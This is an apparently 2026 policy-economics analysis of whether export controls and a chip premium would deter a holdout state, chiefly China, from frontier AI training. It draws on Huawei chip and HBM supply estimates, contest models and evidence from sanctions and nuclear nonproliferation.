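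Xi Jinping's public statements support both views. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic technology that would drive a new industrial revolution. He called for a national effort to master advanced chips and basic software, and for AI research strongly focused on applications. Three months later, he asked officials whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He would be unlikely to worry in public about overbuilding if he thought China was in a desperate race for computing power.

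The government's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, focuses on the use of AI. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but has no comparable target for matching or beating the best American model. *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US* (Choyleva, 2026), by an economist who specialises in China, argues that the country can pursue frontier AI and spread the use of AI at the same time. That is probably closer to Beijing's view than a choice between the two, but it leaves open which would come first if there weren't enough chips for both.

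China's refusal of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is the most telling evidence. A government that expected frontier AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would surely take the chips and keep subsidising Huawei too. It could even reserve them for training, so that Huawei kept the rest of the market. So although the refusal looks like a sacrifice for self-reliance, it is weaker support for the first explanation than it seems.

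In July, Beijing made a limited exception of this kind, letting companies apply for H200s for training while asking them to favour Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. So Beijing cares about frontier training, but not yet enough to let in all the chips its companies want.

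This evidence suggests that China's leaders treat an independent chip industry as essential and frontier AI as important. They may think frontier AI is more urgent than they admit, and avoid saying so because announcing a race would encourage Washington to tighten its controls. Their views could change quickly if a rival gained a clear military advantage from AI.

### From peacetime to an embargo

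Beijing has made Chinese companies pay roughly two to three times what inference would cost on H200s, even though the better chips were on offer. This is unusual, and the closest parallel is South Africa's decision to found Sasol.

China's actions show that it is less willing to pay a premium for frontier training. Its companies avoid training their best models on Ascend chips when they can, and the government relaxed its own import rules to help them do so. Some private buyers may be paying a k of 3.6 or more for grey-market Nvidia chips, but only for small quantities.

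The current premium is probably lower than what China would pay under an embargo, because its developers still have other ways to use Nvidia's chips. The state has also paid little of the premium directly. It could spend far more before the cost competed seriously with defence or other priorities, and losing access to Nvidia altogether would give it a stronger reason to spend more.

In other ways, China's peacetime conduct may overstate the premium it would tolerate. Companies can recover the premium on inference from their customers, but a state that trains a frontier model for strategic reasons might have none. If an embargo on memory and machinery raised k from 5 to 9, Beijing's acceptance of 5 would be a poor guide to whether it would accept 9. The extra cost it has accepted so far, about $10 billion a year, is only an eighth of the premium on a year of frontier research at k = 5.

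The case for expecting China to tolerate a higher premium is stronger for a single model. The $4 billion premium on one final training run is less than half of what China already seems to pay each year, and an embargo would remove the option of waiting for better chips. China has not yet done anything that shows it would pay an extra $80 billion every year to keep up with a leading American company's research.

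## Can a state get enough chips by paying more?

In the short run, money alone probably can't get a holdout enough chips to match a leading American company. A year of that company's research computation would cost the holdout about $100 billion at k = 5, but Huawei doesn't make enough chips for the holdout to spend that much. On Nvidia's best chips, the research takes the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s running all year. In practice, Huawei's chips reach about half as large a share of their theoretical speed as Nvidia's do, so the holdout would need Huawei chips equivalent to about 5.5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026.

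If factories are already making all the chips they can, doubling the budget only doubles the price of each chip. This is a serious objection to treating the premium as a question of price. However, a government can take the chips its companies already have and use them to train one model. That would probably be enough to repeat the largest training run on record, but not to keep up as the frontier advances.

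### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster and come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, it reaches only 6%. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from how much memory it could obtain from each source and how many chips that memory would equip. The last column of the table is based on each chip's speed.

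| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory similar to that in phones, slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 | 160,000 |

The total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. McGuire estimated that Huawei's computing power in 2026 would be under 3% of Nvidia's with one million chips and about 4% with two million.

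The split between memory sources is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei doesn't say who makes its memory, so some of those 240,000 chips may use foreign memory or may not exist yet.

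An embargo would leave Huawei with only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could then stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Because Nvidia's output is growing quickly, Huawei's would still rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. If the coalition has paused frontier training, Huawei's total output matters more than its size relative to Nvidia's.

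### Why memory is the bottleneck

HBM is difficult to make because manufacturers have to thin memory dies, stack them and connect them with tiny vertical wires. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, makes plenty of ordinary memory but is devoting only about 9% of its wafers to HBM this year. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that less than half of CXMT's wafers would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks, but the company hadn't installed the equipment to convert its lines. A state could pay to speed up the conversion if it could get the machines.

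A state could also pay smugglers. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarises an investigation by The Information into one route. American rules classify a packaged chip by its processor, so packaging firms outside China attach restricted memory to weak processors that nobody wants. Couriers take the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder to remove the memory, and many stacks crack or warp. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The investigation relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no figures for how much memory is smuggled, but Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory, which suggests a severe shortage.

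Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. But if the broker's "unit" is a stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, the current price is $111 to $167 per gigabyte, and the memory would cost roughly $300 billion to $440 billion. Buying that much would push the price up further, and a coalition that included South Korea would presumably close the loophole.

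A state can buy far more before an embargo takes effect than after. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that China had accumulated. A coalition that announced its embargo months in advance would give a holdout the same opportunity to stockpile.

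### Wafers, packaging and tools

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis are much more optimistic about processors than about memory. They conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. With enough HBM, they thought, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026, over three times Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends. With only Chinese HBM, they expected 250,000 to 300,000. That is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

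A rough calculation supports their view that SMIC isn't the bottleneck. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 143 of the 400 mm² dies used in Huawei's newest chips. If 35% of the dies work, each chip needs two dies, and 20% of the packages fail, one wafer yields about 20 finished chips. Making all the 950PRs and 950DTs in the table would then take about 4,500 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's 2026 capacity. Even if only 10% of the dies worked, it would take about a quarter of that capacity. These percentages are only a rough guide because not all of that capacity can run SMIC's newest process.

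Packaging is less of a problem for now. Epoch AI notes that Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience assembling chips and can still import most of the machines for bonding dies together. They will need these machines because Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation, mainly by fitting more silicon into each package.

Many of the bonding and wafer-thinning machines come from the Netherlands, Austria and Japan, so a broad coalition could cut off the supply. But CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and Patel and colleagues think it can substitute older, slower bonding machines without adding much to its costs. A ban on tools would therefore hurt a holdout later than a ban on memory would, once its stockpiled machines were all in use or starting to wear out.

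### What an extra yuan buys

Economists measure how well supply responds to price by its elasticity, ε, the percentage increase in quantity when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, multiplying the budget by B multiplies the number of chips by

B^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

When ε is zero, paying more doesn't increase the number of chips. Huawei's 320,000 950DTs would cost about $12 billion at September's price of $37,255. If buyers spent $24 billion, they would get the same 320,000 chips at twice the price, and k would roughly double too. With an ε of 0.2, doubling the budget would buy 12% more chips at a 78% higher price.

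Nobody has measured ε for Chinese AI chips, but it currently looks very low. The price of a 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September, according to Reuters. Yet Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had already sold out by late August. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them because of the memory shortage and demand from other customers, according to *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (快科技, 2026).

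One buyer can still get more chips by outbidding the rest. Reuters reports that the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000 chips, partly by handing over chips it had meant to use itself. The diverted chips gave ByteDance more computing power but didn't add to the national total. A government can order Huawei to deliver to it first, without outbidding anyone.

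New supply takes much longer. A memory maker needs at least 18 months to start new production, according to Caixin Global's *Memory shortage creates space for China's lesser-known chipmakers* (2025), and Epoch AI allows another five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished AI chip. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) suggest that each building on Huawei's data centre campus in Inner Mongolia took about two years from the start of work on its shell to full operation. A government could put up buildings while the chips were in production, so a new memory factory ordered today would probably lead to working clusters in about two years.

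TrendForce cites a report that CXMT plans a large expansion of its HBM3E production in 2027, so a crash programme wouldn't start from nothing. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China makes two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, 14 to 20 times as many as in 2026. By then, a state willing to pay more would have a much better chance of getting enough chips for a large research programme. But the scenario assumes that Chinese factories can keep getting equipment, which an embargo would put in doubt.

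### Putting the chips to work on one model

A holdout doesn't need as many chips as Nvidia makes, since a single training run uses only a small part of the world's computing power. If China ran all 880,000 H100-equivalents from this year's production for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilisation, the total in 16-bit arithmetic would be

880,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

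The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. In theory, the pooled chips could do more than four times as much computation.

They would do much less in practice. The 950PR's memory moves only 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, because Huawei designed it to process users' prompts, not to train models. Crashes and restarts reduce the total further. The table assumes, as for LongCat, that the cluster makes progress 60% of the time.

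| Chips in the run | Share of time running | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ascends made in 2026 | 100% | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 |
| Without the 950PR | 100% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 |
| Without the 950PR | 60% | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 |
| Only the 910C | 60% | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |

Sixty per cent is generous for a cluster this large. Without the 950PRs, the pool would contain 750,000 chips, fifteen times Meituan's 50,000. If each chip failed once in ten years on average, a failure would interrupt a 50,000-chip run every hour and three-quarters, and a 750,000-chip run every seven minutes. Engineers would have to design the run to carry on without the failed machines.

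The chips would also have to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI says Huawei's new system connects 8,192 chips, but chips far apart in it share links that can become congested. The 950DTs alone would fill 39 of these systems. Cunningham says chips from different makers can't simply be combined in one training run, because they use different software, networks and number formats. Two generations of Ascend would probably be easier to combine, though the faster chips might have to wait for the slower ones. The last row of the table is therefore the most believable.

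The chips would also be hard to house in one place. Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The 910Cs alone would fill four such campuses. Unless the government moved the chips, a pooled run would have to span several sites, which no Chinese developer is known to have done at this scale.

A government might do better by pooling the Nvidia chips already in the country. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, at 40% utilisation and 90% uptime. The real total would be lower because the chips belong to many owners and include different models, but they would still be a holdout's best training hardware. An embargo would make them hard to repair or replace, but it couldn't take them away.

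Even a state that matched Grok 4 could be behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If unpublished runs have kept to that trend since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times what the 910Cs could do in 100 days. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that estimates for recent undisclosed models are uncertain.

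### Trading time for chips

A state short of chips can let each training run take longer, since half as many chips can do the same work in about twice the time. In his analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Cunningham estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3's, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 2.4 million chip-days on Ascend 950DTs, which could be 27,000 chips for 90 days or 81,000 for 30 days.

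Huawei makes enough chips for the 90-day run, which would need an estimated 27,000, or 8% of this year's 950DTs. The estimate depends heavily on how well the cluster performs, and across Cunningham's full range, the run could need from 18,000 to 81,000 chips. He thinks 50,000 to 100,000 chips, available for much of a year, could support the whole development programme for such a model, including experiments.

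By the same arithmetic, a coalition couldn't rely on a shortage of chips to keep a holdout under a low training limit. MIRI proposes a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the efficiency assumed for LongCat, fewer than a thousand 910Cs could reach that in 90 days, and Huawei makes more than that many every day.

At Cunningham's rate, a run as large as Grok 4's would take about 51 million chip-days, or more than five months on all of this year's 950DTs. On 50,000 chips it would take nearly three years, and its methods would be badly out of date by the end.

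There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. A laboratory with a fixed deadline can start early and get more computing time, or start late and use better methods. If methods improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is

1 ÷ g = 1 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.4 years

Beyond that, the laboratory would get a better model by starting later. If methods improved half as fast, as they might in a holdout with little computing power for research, the limit would be 2.9 years. Slow training is therefore reasonable for a holdout if the frontier has stopped advancing, but a state in a close race would lose the time it is trying to save.

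### What pooling would cost

Pooling would take chips away from other users. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham finds that a fleet that size could plausibly serve DeepSeek's current customers, not counting its free chatbot, and do much of the further training its models need. The pool would hold 750,000 chips, 47 times as many as DeepSeek reportedly had.

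Lost sales could reach about $13.5 billion over 100 days if 320,000 950DTs each brought in $17.60 an hour, DeepSeek's reported income from a 950-series card. That is more than three times the $4 billion premium on a final training run. It is an upper limit, because so much capacity would force prices down and many cards would sit idle at night. Still, the services people lost could easily be worth more than the extra money spent on chips.

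Other developers would have to postpone their own models, and the chosen developer would need the chips for more than 100 days. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the programme's computation. If so, a 100-day run would require at least another 400 days of work on the same chips. Copying known methods would reduce this, and chips from Cambricon and other makers could handle many of the experiments, which don't need one huge cluster.

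Making more AI chips would also mean Huawei could make fewer phones. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors on the same production lines, and a wafer that provides 20 AI chips could instead provide about 320 phone processors, so each extra AI chip would mean about 16 fewer phones. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making phone chips. But cutting them now would mostly free up wafers for AI processors that Huawei doesn't have enough HBM to complete.

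Taking memory away from phones would help more, and phones and AI chips already compete for it. This year's 950PRs, with 128 gigabytes each, use as much memory as eight million 12-gigabyte phones. *Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor raise smartphone prices as memory costs surge* (Hou) reports that the three companies raised phone prices by up to 1,000 yuan ($140) in September as AI demand made memory scarcer. If CXMT converted its production lines to HBM faster, Chinese consumers would probably pay for part of the AI programme through still higher prices for phones and computers.

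## When would a higher price change a state's decision?

A higher price makes a state give up on frontier AI only if the project was barely worth its cost at the lower price. At a k of 5, a state that considers AI decisive would be more likely to start later or do less than to give up. Its choice also depends on whether its rivals have paused, which would let it take its time over a fixed target, or are still racing, in which case its spending has to compete with theirs.

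### A fixed target

Suppose the coalition has paused and the holdout wants to reach a known level of AI. Let C be the cost on the best chips, p the chance of success and V the value of success to the state. The state goes ahead if

k × C < p × V

so the highest k it will accept is p × V ÷ C.

If C is $20 billion, the cost of a year of frontier research computation, and p is one half, a government that expects mainly commercial benefits, worth $60 billion, would accept a k of up to 1.5. A government that expects a decisive advantage worth $2 trillion, about a tenth of China's annual income, would accept a k of up to 50, far above any estimate for Huawei's chips. If the methods were already known and the state needed only a $1 billion final run, these limits would rise to 30 and 1,000.

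The project is worthwhile at k = 2 if V is more than $80 billion, and at k = 5 if V is more than $200 billion. An embargo that raises k from 2 to 5 therefore stops only governments whose valuation lies between those figures.

Inferior chips can also lower p, the chance of success, as DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascends suggests. If inferior chips halved p, the government would need to value success at $400 billion to accept a k of 5.

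Leaders can't know V in advance. Suppose they think frontier AI is probably worth $60 billion to them but might be worth $2 trillion. At k = 5, they would go ahead if they thought the higher figure had just a 7% chance of being right. At k = 10, that chance would have to be about 18%. One alarming demonstration by a rival could raise their estimate of the chance from 7% to more than 18%, cancelling the effect of the doubled price.

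The state can also wait for its own chips to improve. Suppose it values success at $400 billion, so that its limit is k = 10. Each year of delay reduces the benefit by 10%, while its chips become 30% more cost-effective. Waiting another year pays as long as the saving on chips is larger than the lost benefit. Ignoring interest, the best starting dates are:

| k today | Cost of starting now, $ billion | Best time to start | Cost at that time, $ billion |
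|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | Now | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | In 1 year | 77 |
| 8 | 160 | In 4 years | 56 |
| 10 | 200 | In 6 years | 41 |

So a price well below a state's limit can still delay the state by years. The delays would be shorter if leaders feared the coalition might end its pause, and longer if training methods were improving too.

### A race in which more computation improves the odds

If the coalition denies chips to the holdout but keeps training, the holdout has to compete. Economists often model such a race as a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The model comes from *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock 2001, first published in 1980), an essay on lobbying in which Tullock disputed the common assumption that competitors together spend as much as the prize is worth.

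Let x be the holdout's computation and y its rival's, both priced at what they would cost on the best chips. The prize is worth V to each side. The holdout's expected gain is

x × V ÷ (x + y) − k × x

and its rival's is the same with x and y exchanged and k = 1. Each side adds computation until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings:

- for the holdout, y × V ÷ (x + y)² = k
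- for its rival, x × V ÷ (x + y)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives y = kx, so the rival uses k times as much computation as the holdout. Putting this into the second equation gives x = V ÷ (1 + k)². The holdout therefore spends kV ÷ (1 + k)² and wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + k). Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the general version for any number of competitors with different costs.

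| k | Spending by each side, as a share of V | Holdout's computation, compared with k = 1 | Holdout's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 100% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 44% | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 11% | 1/6 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 3% | 1/11 |

The holdout never drops out, because the first few chips always improve its chances enough to justify their cost. But it doesn't spend enough to make up for the inferior chips. If each side would spend $20 billion a year at k = 1, V is $80 billion. At k = 5, the holdout would spend about $11 billion and get as much computation as $2.2 billion would buy on the best chips. Matching what its rival would have bought at k = 1 would cost $100 billion.

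If each side's chance is proportional to its computation raised to a power r, the holdout's chance becomes 1 ÷ (1 + kʳ). Greenblatt's rough equation for software progress gives computation an exponent of 0.45, which makes the holdout's chance about one in three at k = 5. The holdout could raise its chance by hiring more researchers.

A holdout can also make up for expensive chips by valuing the prize more than its rival does. If it values the prize v times as much, its chance of winning is v ÷ (v + k). At k = 5, a holdout that values the prize five times as much has even odds, but it spends five times as much money as its rival. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) calls a contest balanced when one side's strength exactly offsets the other's motivation.

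A more determined holdout also makes its rival spend more. Nti's *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* finds that both sides increase their efforts when the weaker one values the prize more, but that the weaker one cuts back when the stronger one values it more. An embargo that convinces the holdout's leaders that AI is vital could therefore intensify the race even as it makes their chips more expensive.

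### A race that the largest effort always wins

Some people expect that the first state to build superintelligent AI will gain a permanent advantage, leaving nothing for the runner-up. An all-pay auction, in which both sides pay for their effort and the larger effort always wins, fits that case better. A Tullock contest approaches this model as r becomes very large.

At k = 5, the holdout would never buy more than V ÷ 5 of computation, because that much would cost it the whole value of the prize. Its rival can match that amount and still keep most of the prize's value. But neither side can settle on a predictable amount, because the other would buy slightly more and win. In the only stable outcome, both sides vary their amounts unpredictably, and the holdout often buys none.

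*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) shows that competitors who value a prize less tend to stay out. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) gives the exact solution and shows that a higher cost of effort has the same effect as a lower valuation. At a premium of k, meaning the holdout pays k times what its rival pays for the same effort, the holdout stays out with probability 1 − 1/k.

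| k | Chance that the holdout stays out | Holdout's chance of winning | Average spending by each side, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 80% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 0.05 |

The 80% is better understood as how confident an outsider could be that the state wouldn't compete, because governments don't make decisions like this at random.

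Real AI competition probably falls between the two kinds of race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. Companies a few months behind the frontier still find customers, so today's market looks more like a Tullock contest, though a race for superintelligence might not.

### How a pause weakens the deterrent

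In both races, a premium discourages the holdout because its rival can buy the same computation for less. If both sides value the prize equally, its size doesn't affect the holdout's chances. A pause removes the rival, so the size of the prize matters again. At k = 5, a holdout would probably stay out of a winner-takes-all race but would readily pursue a fixed target worth $2 trillion.

The coalition could restore some of the deterrent by threatening to resume training if the holdout gets close, but it would need time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader when the leader stops. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. These figures are from an illustrative scenario, not measurements of any country.

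The model also gives a rough estimate of how long a premium would delay the follower. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computation. With a fifth of the computation, the follower's own research would go a little less than half as fast, and it would need about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. The delay is only four months because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, which spread regardless of the price of its chips.

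### Fear of unsafe AI

A government that thinks its own AI might cause a catastrophe has a reason to stop at any price. If the project adds a probability q of a disaster that would cost the state D, it goes ahead only if

k × C < p × V − q × D

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a state that races runs a 15% risk of disaster. A government that values success at $2 trillion and thinks it has a 50% chance of achieving it then wouldn't proceed, even with free chips, if it thought the disaster would cost more than $6.7 trillion, about a third of China's annual income. Losing control of a superintelligent AI could cost far more. Persuading the holdout's leaders that the danger is real could therefore achieve more than any increase in k.

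But q counts only the danger that the state adds. If its rivals are racing anyway, much of the danger exists whatever it does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two competitors whose progress brings both closer to disaster. When the risk is high enough compared with the gains from further progress, each wants to stop, but only if the other does too. If each would find out only after a long delay that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. This is a reason for a coalition to make its pause easy to check, even for a state that hasn't joined.

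*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding such a race. They may race anyway if the prize is attractive enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares competing AI laboratories with laboratories that follow a common rule. In its model, when racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between the two. The share falls to 69% when the risk is 25%. Both figures would be lower if the model first made each laboratory count all the danger it creates.

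Higher prices might also affect how carefully a holdout develops AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that when all competitors are alike, more expensive computation improves safety only if performance scales faster with resources than safety does. The result doesn't apply directly here, because only the holdout pays the premium, but it suggests that a state short of computation may cut back on safety tests first.

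### Politics, other uses for the money and extra penalties

The people who decide to pay the premium may not be the people who bear it. If leaders care about only a share s of the extra cost, they act as if the premium were

1 + s × (k − 1)

At k = 5 and s = 0.25, they behave as though k were 2. In China, companies and their customers pay most of today's premium, so its leaders may feel less pressure than the total cost suggests. An embargo also creates supporters for the programme. Domestic chipmakers benefit when their foreign competitors are shut out, and Kumar argues that American controls made chips a matter of national pride.

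A state would pay less extra for inferior chips if the money had other valuable uses. If each dollar would bring in $1.50 elsewhere, every limit on k in the fixed-target model falls by a third. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a race for superintelligence could draw resources away from safer civilian uses of AI, such as medical research.

The coalition could also impose penalties such as tariffs or financial sanctions. In the fixed-target model, a $100 billion penalty has the same effect as raising k from 5 to 10 on a $20 billion programme. A penalty of that size is only 0.5% of China's annual income, so a broad trade penalty could easily outweigh the chip premium. It would also hurt the coalition's own exporters and consumers, which makes the threat less credible. Sabotage would instead reduce p.

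Denying a state access to good foreign models could backfire, because a state that can use them gains less from building its own. Cutting off access therefore raises V at the same time as the chip embargo raises k. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, an order that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as the first American export control on an AI model itself.

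Rewards for joining a non-proliferation regime might work better on states that are less convinced. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that countries would join one partly to keep their access to advanced chips. It also proposes loosening restrictions on China in return for verifiable assurances. Access to chips would be a strong incentive for a country with no chip industry, but a weaker one for China, which has been turning away chips it could buy.

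### What economic sanctions have achieved

Sanctions provide the closest large body of evidence on whether raising a government's costs changes its policy. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 204 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case twice, from one to four, for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted and for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of nine or more as a success.

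By that standard, 34% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 51% for modest demands, such as releasing a prisoner, but about 30% for major policy changes and for attempts to weaken a country's military. Giving up frontier AI would be a major policy change for a state that considered it decisive.

Pape argues in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that even these rates are much too high. He rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five, or 4% of all the cases. He found that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Pape's standard is strict, because he gives sanctions no credit when another explanation is at least as convincing. The true rate probably lies between his figure and the study's, but neither gives much reason to expect a determined state to back down.

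The successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data also cost the target a few per cent of its national income on average. A year of frontier research at k = 5 would cost China an extra 0.4%. If governments change their minds because of economic losses, the chip premium is probably too small to change China's decision on its own.

Both studies leave out most cases in which a government gave way before anyone imposed sanctions, or never took the action that would have provoked them. Their results therefore apply more to stubborn governments than to hesitant ones. They also measure concessions, but a chip embargo can reduce what a state is able to train even if the state concedes nothing.

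### Nuclear supply controls

Research on nuclear weapons fills some of this gap, because it covers states that never started a programme. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) analysed countries from 1950 to 2000, along with a set of American sanctions episodes. After American law made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way, but states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one.

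The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with less to lose, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Similarly, penalties on AI might keep a dozen middle-sized states from trying while having almost no effect on China's decision, and the coalition would get little credit for the states it deterred.

Controls on nuclear equipment are a closer parallel to a chip embargo, because both make a project harder without directly punishing the government. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) traces the development of uranium centrifuges in about twenty countries and concludes that many states can build simple centrifuges with modest resources and little foreign help, so supply controls can't reliably stop them. Advanced chips are a better target for controls, because no country can make them cheaply with a small team of engineers and ordinary machine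 tools.

The evidence for delay is stronger. Hymans reports in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that all seven countries that began dedicated weapons programmes before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's programme was unresolved.

Supply controls became much tighter in the 1970s, but they probably don't explain all ten extra years. Hymans mostly blames bad management, especially by authoritarian leaders who interfered with their scientists. The later countries also tended to have weaker scientific institutions. Controls may have made these problems worse by forcing programmes to rely on smugglers and unfamiliar equipment. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Koch argues that such indirect effects are important, because controls can slow and frustrate a programme without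 stopping it.

States sometimes abandon a slow programme because, in the meantime, governments change, allies offer protection or diplomats make a deal. But China is unlikely to face a 17-year delay. Hymans counts it among the early successes, since it tested a bomb in 1964 after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, and its engineers have far greater resources today.

### Does cost deter a determined state?

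The argument that cost barely matters starts from the fixed-target model. Kumar adds that China can offset the price of inferior chips through better software, cheaper energy and cheaper engineers. Many uses, from facial recognition to logistics, don't need the best chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a high-performing model at a much lower cost than its American competitors.

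Controls may also reduce the premium they create. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax controls let the rival evade them. A chipmaker with guaranteed customers can afford to improve a manufacturing process whose chips nobody would otherwise buy. *High Technology Competition*, a textbook chapter, cites Huawei's 2023 phone chip as evidence of determination to innovate, but notes that the chip was costly and inefficient to make.

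These arguments are convincing about whether China would build some kind of advanced AI, but less convincing about how much it would build. DeepSeek trained its successful models largely on Nvidia chips, and efficient methods are worth even more to a laboratory with more computation. In the Tullock contest, a holdout at k = 5 still competes, but it buys only a ninth of the computation it would otherwise have bought. A coalition therefore shouldn't expect the premium to stop China, but could expect it to considerably limit the number of experiments, models and AI agents China could run.

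FDD (2025), an American think tank that favours tighter controls, makes this more modest case, arguing that well-chosen controls raise China's costs and both delay and degrade the frontier AI it can train and use. The nuclear evidence supports the claim about delay, and Miller's results suggest that controls affect less committed states, which the example of China can't show.

The value of a delay depends on when transformative AI arrives. According to an issue brief by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, the case for chip controls rests on the prediction that it will come within two or three years. If so, delaying China's start by a year could matter enormously. If transformative AI takes fifteen years, China would have time to develop its own EUV machines and replace most of the foreign supply chain, and the embargo would have given it a strong reason to do so.
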